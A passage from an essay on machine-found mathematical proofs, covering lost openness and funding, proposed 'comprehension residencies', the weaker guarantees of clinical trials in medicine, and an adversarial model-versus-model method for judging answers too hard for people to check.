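Some mathematicians may respond by sharing less. Gamburd cites The Economist's worry that they will give up their culture of openness to avoid being scooped, as Buckmaster and Alpöge were. In 1947, Alan Turing similarly predicted that experts might protect their jobs from computers by surrounding their work with mystery and "well-chosen gibberish". Harris has asked people not to formalise his work for machines, but admits he cannot enforce this. If many others followed him, human mathematics would also become harder for people to learn.

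### What each side would have to show

The argument depends partly on whether unexplained proofs lead to new mathematics. People have already used machine-found theorems as black boxes, as Cao and colleagues did with OpenAI's vortex. Using the *method* of a machine-found proof is harder, and the best example so far is the attempt to apply OpenAI's Euler construction to water seeping through sand. That attempt came after somebody had written an exposition of the construction, which fits Collas's view that explanation comes first. A few papers in three months are not enough to settle the question.

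Collas would have a strong case if, ten years from now, mathematicians still cited machine-found theorems only for their statements and the surrounding fields had run out of questions. Defenders of certified truth would need examples of fields that kept producing new problems and applications even though nobody had explained their central theorems. Litt's view is the hardest to test, since he could count almost any activity in the library as mathematics, but it would be weaker if few people wanted to enter the library.

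Training and funding could also be lost. Park (2026), in *The Wandering Must Continue*, argues that a country cannot rebuild its mathematical capacity on demand, because a mathematician takes ten to fifteen years to train and learns mostly from other mathematicians. He fears that funders will conclude that nobody needs to pay for comprehension once machines can generate and check proofs. His example is West Virginia University, which voted in 2023 to close its master's and doctoral programmes in mathematics. Harris reports that American cuts this year removed 200 doctoral places. Neither case shows that AI is to blame. West Virginia made its cuts to close a budget deficit, before AI systems could prove anything important. But a department already short of money will find it harder to argue for new posts if administrators believe that machines now do the work.

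Park proposes "comprehension residencies", paid positions in which mathematicians would work through a major machine-found proof, simplify it and publish an explanation. The cost looks manageable. If each of OpenAI's 372 families needed one person for six months, the whole release would take 186 years of work, or about 19 million dollars at an assumed 100,000 dollars a year. By comparison, Gamburd cites Mowshowitz's estimate that the Navier–Stokes run would have cost a customer about 22 million dollars at retail prices, although NPR's estimate was lower. Finding enough people with the right knowledge would be harder, and the doctoral programmes train those people.

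### Fields without a proof checker

Most subjects have no equivalent of Lean. Gamburd quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who thinks current systems can invent and check new solutions only in mathematics, in coding and in situations that software can simulate accurately. The computer scientist Daniel Spielman expects slower progress in medicine because an AI system there cannot tell by itself what works.

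A clinical trial is the closest thing medicine has to a proof checker, but its guarantee is much weaker. A proof about every whole number covers all of them, whereas a trial covers only the patients who took part, for as long as it lasted. If a drug has a fatal side effect in one patient out of 10,000, the chance that a trial of 1,000 patients misses it is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent.

Medicine loses more than mathematics does when an explanation is missing, because a mathematician can still be certain that a theorem is true without one. Doctors have often used treatments that nobody could explain. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but John Vane did not work out how it relieves pain and inflammation until 1971. In the meantime, doctors could see from decades of experience whether patients improved. When an AI system recommends an unusual treatment for one patient and cannot give a reason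 that doctors can assess, there may be no trial of similar patients to consult. Understanding how a drug works also helps doctors predict what it will do to people unlike those it was tested on.

Park wants governments to set up independent offices, modelled on air-safety investigators, whose mathematicians would examine machine-generated reasoning in medicine, finance and infrastructure. When something fails, he says, the important question is usually what the model left out, which no certificate can show. He does not explain how mathematicians would recognise a missing medical fact, so such an office would need doctors at least as much as mathematicians.

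Researchers who evaluate AI systems face the same problem when the answers are too hard for them to judge. Marro and colleagues call this the post-comprehension regime, and suggest that people should judge narrow claims about errors instead of whole answers. A reader who can't tell whether a 50-page argument is correct can often tell whether one alleged mistake is real. In their method:

1. One model writes a question and its own answer. The other models attack both, and the question is dropped if any attack succeeds.
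2. A second model answers the question.
3. The first model either accepts that answer or identifies a specific fault, such as a counterexample to one of its steps.
4. Other models judge the alleged fault. If they disagree, people look at that claim alone.

An answer counts as correct if nobody establishes a fault within a fixed budget of effort. The researchers then estimate each model's strength s and each question's difficulty d from the results, using the formula

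chance that the answer survives = 1 / (1 + e^(d − s))

If s equals d, the chance is one half, and if s exceeds d by 1, it is about 73 per cent. They tested the method on eight models. The scores agreed fairly well with those from human-designed benchmarks, and the ranking hardly changed when weaker models replaced the human judges.

A confirmed fault shows that an answer is wrong, but an answer that passes may still contain a mistake that no critic found. Critics that share a blind spot will all miss the same mistake, as two of the checkers did with the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

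Under one of the rules, a critic can also win by showing that an answer omits or fails to explain a crucial step, so that nobody could check the answer in the time available. A correct answer can therefore lose because it is obscure, whereas Lean accepts any valid proof, however obscure.

Marro and colleagues tested the method only in mathematics, and they say it works best where a wrong answer contains a mistake that people can check separately. Some medical errors are like that, such as a dose ten times too high or a drug the patient is allergic to. But if a patient dies after a doctor follows an AI system's advice, nobody can find out whether a different treatment would have saved her.
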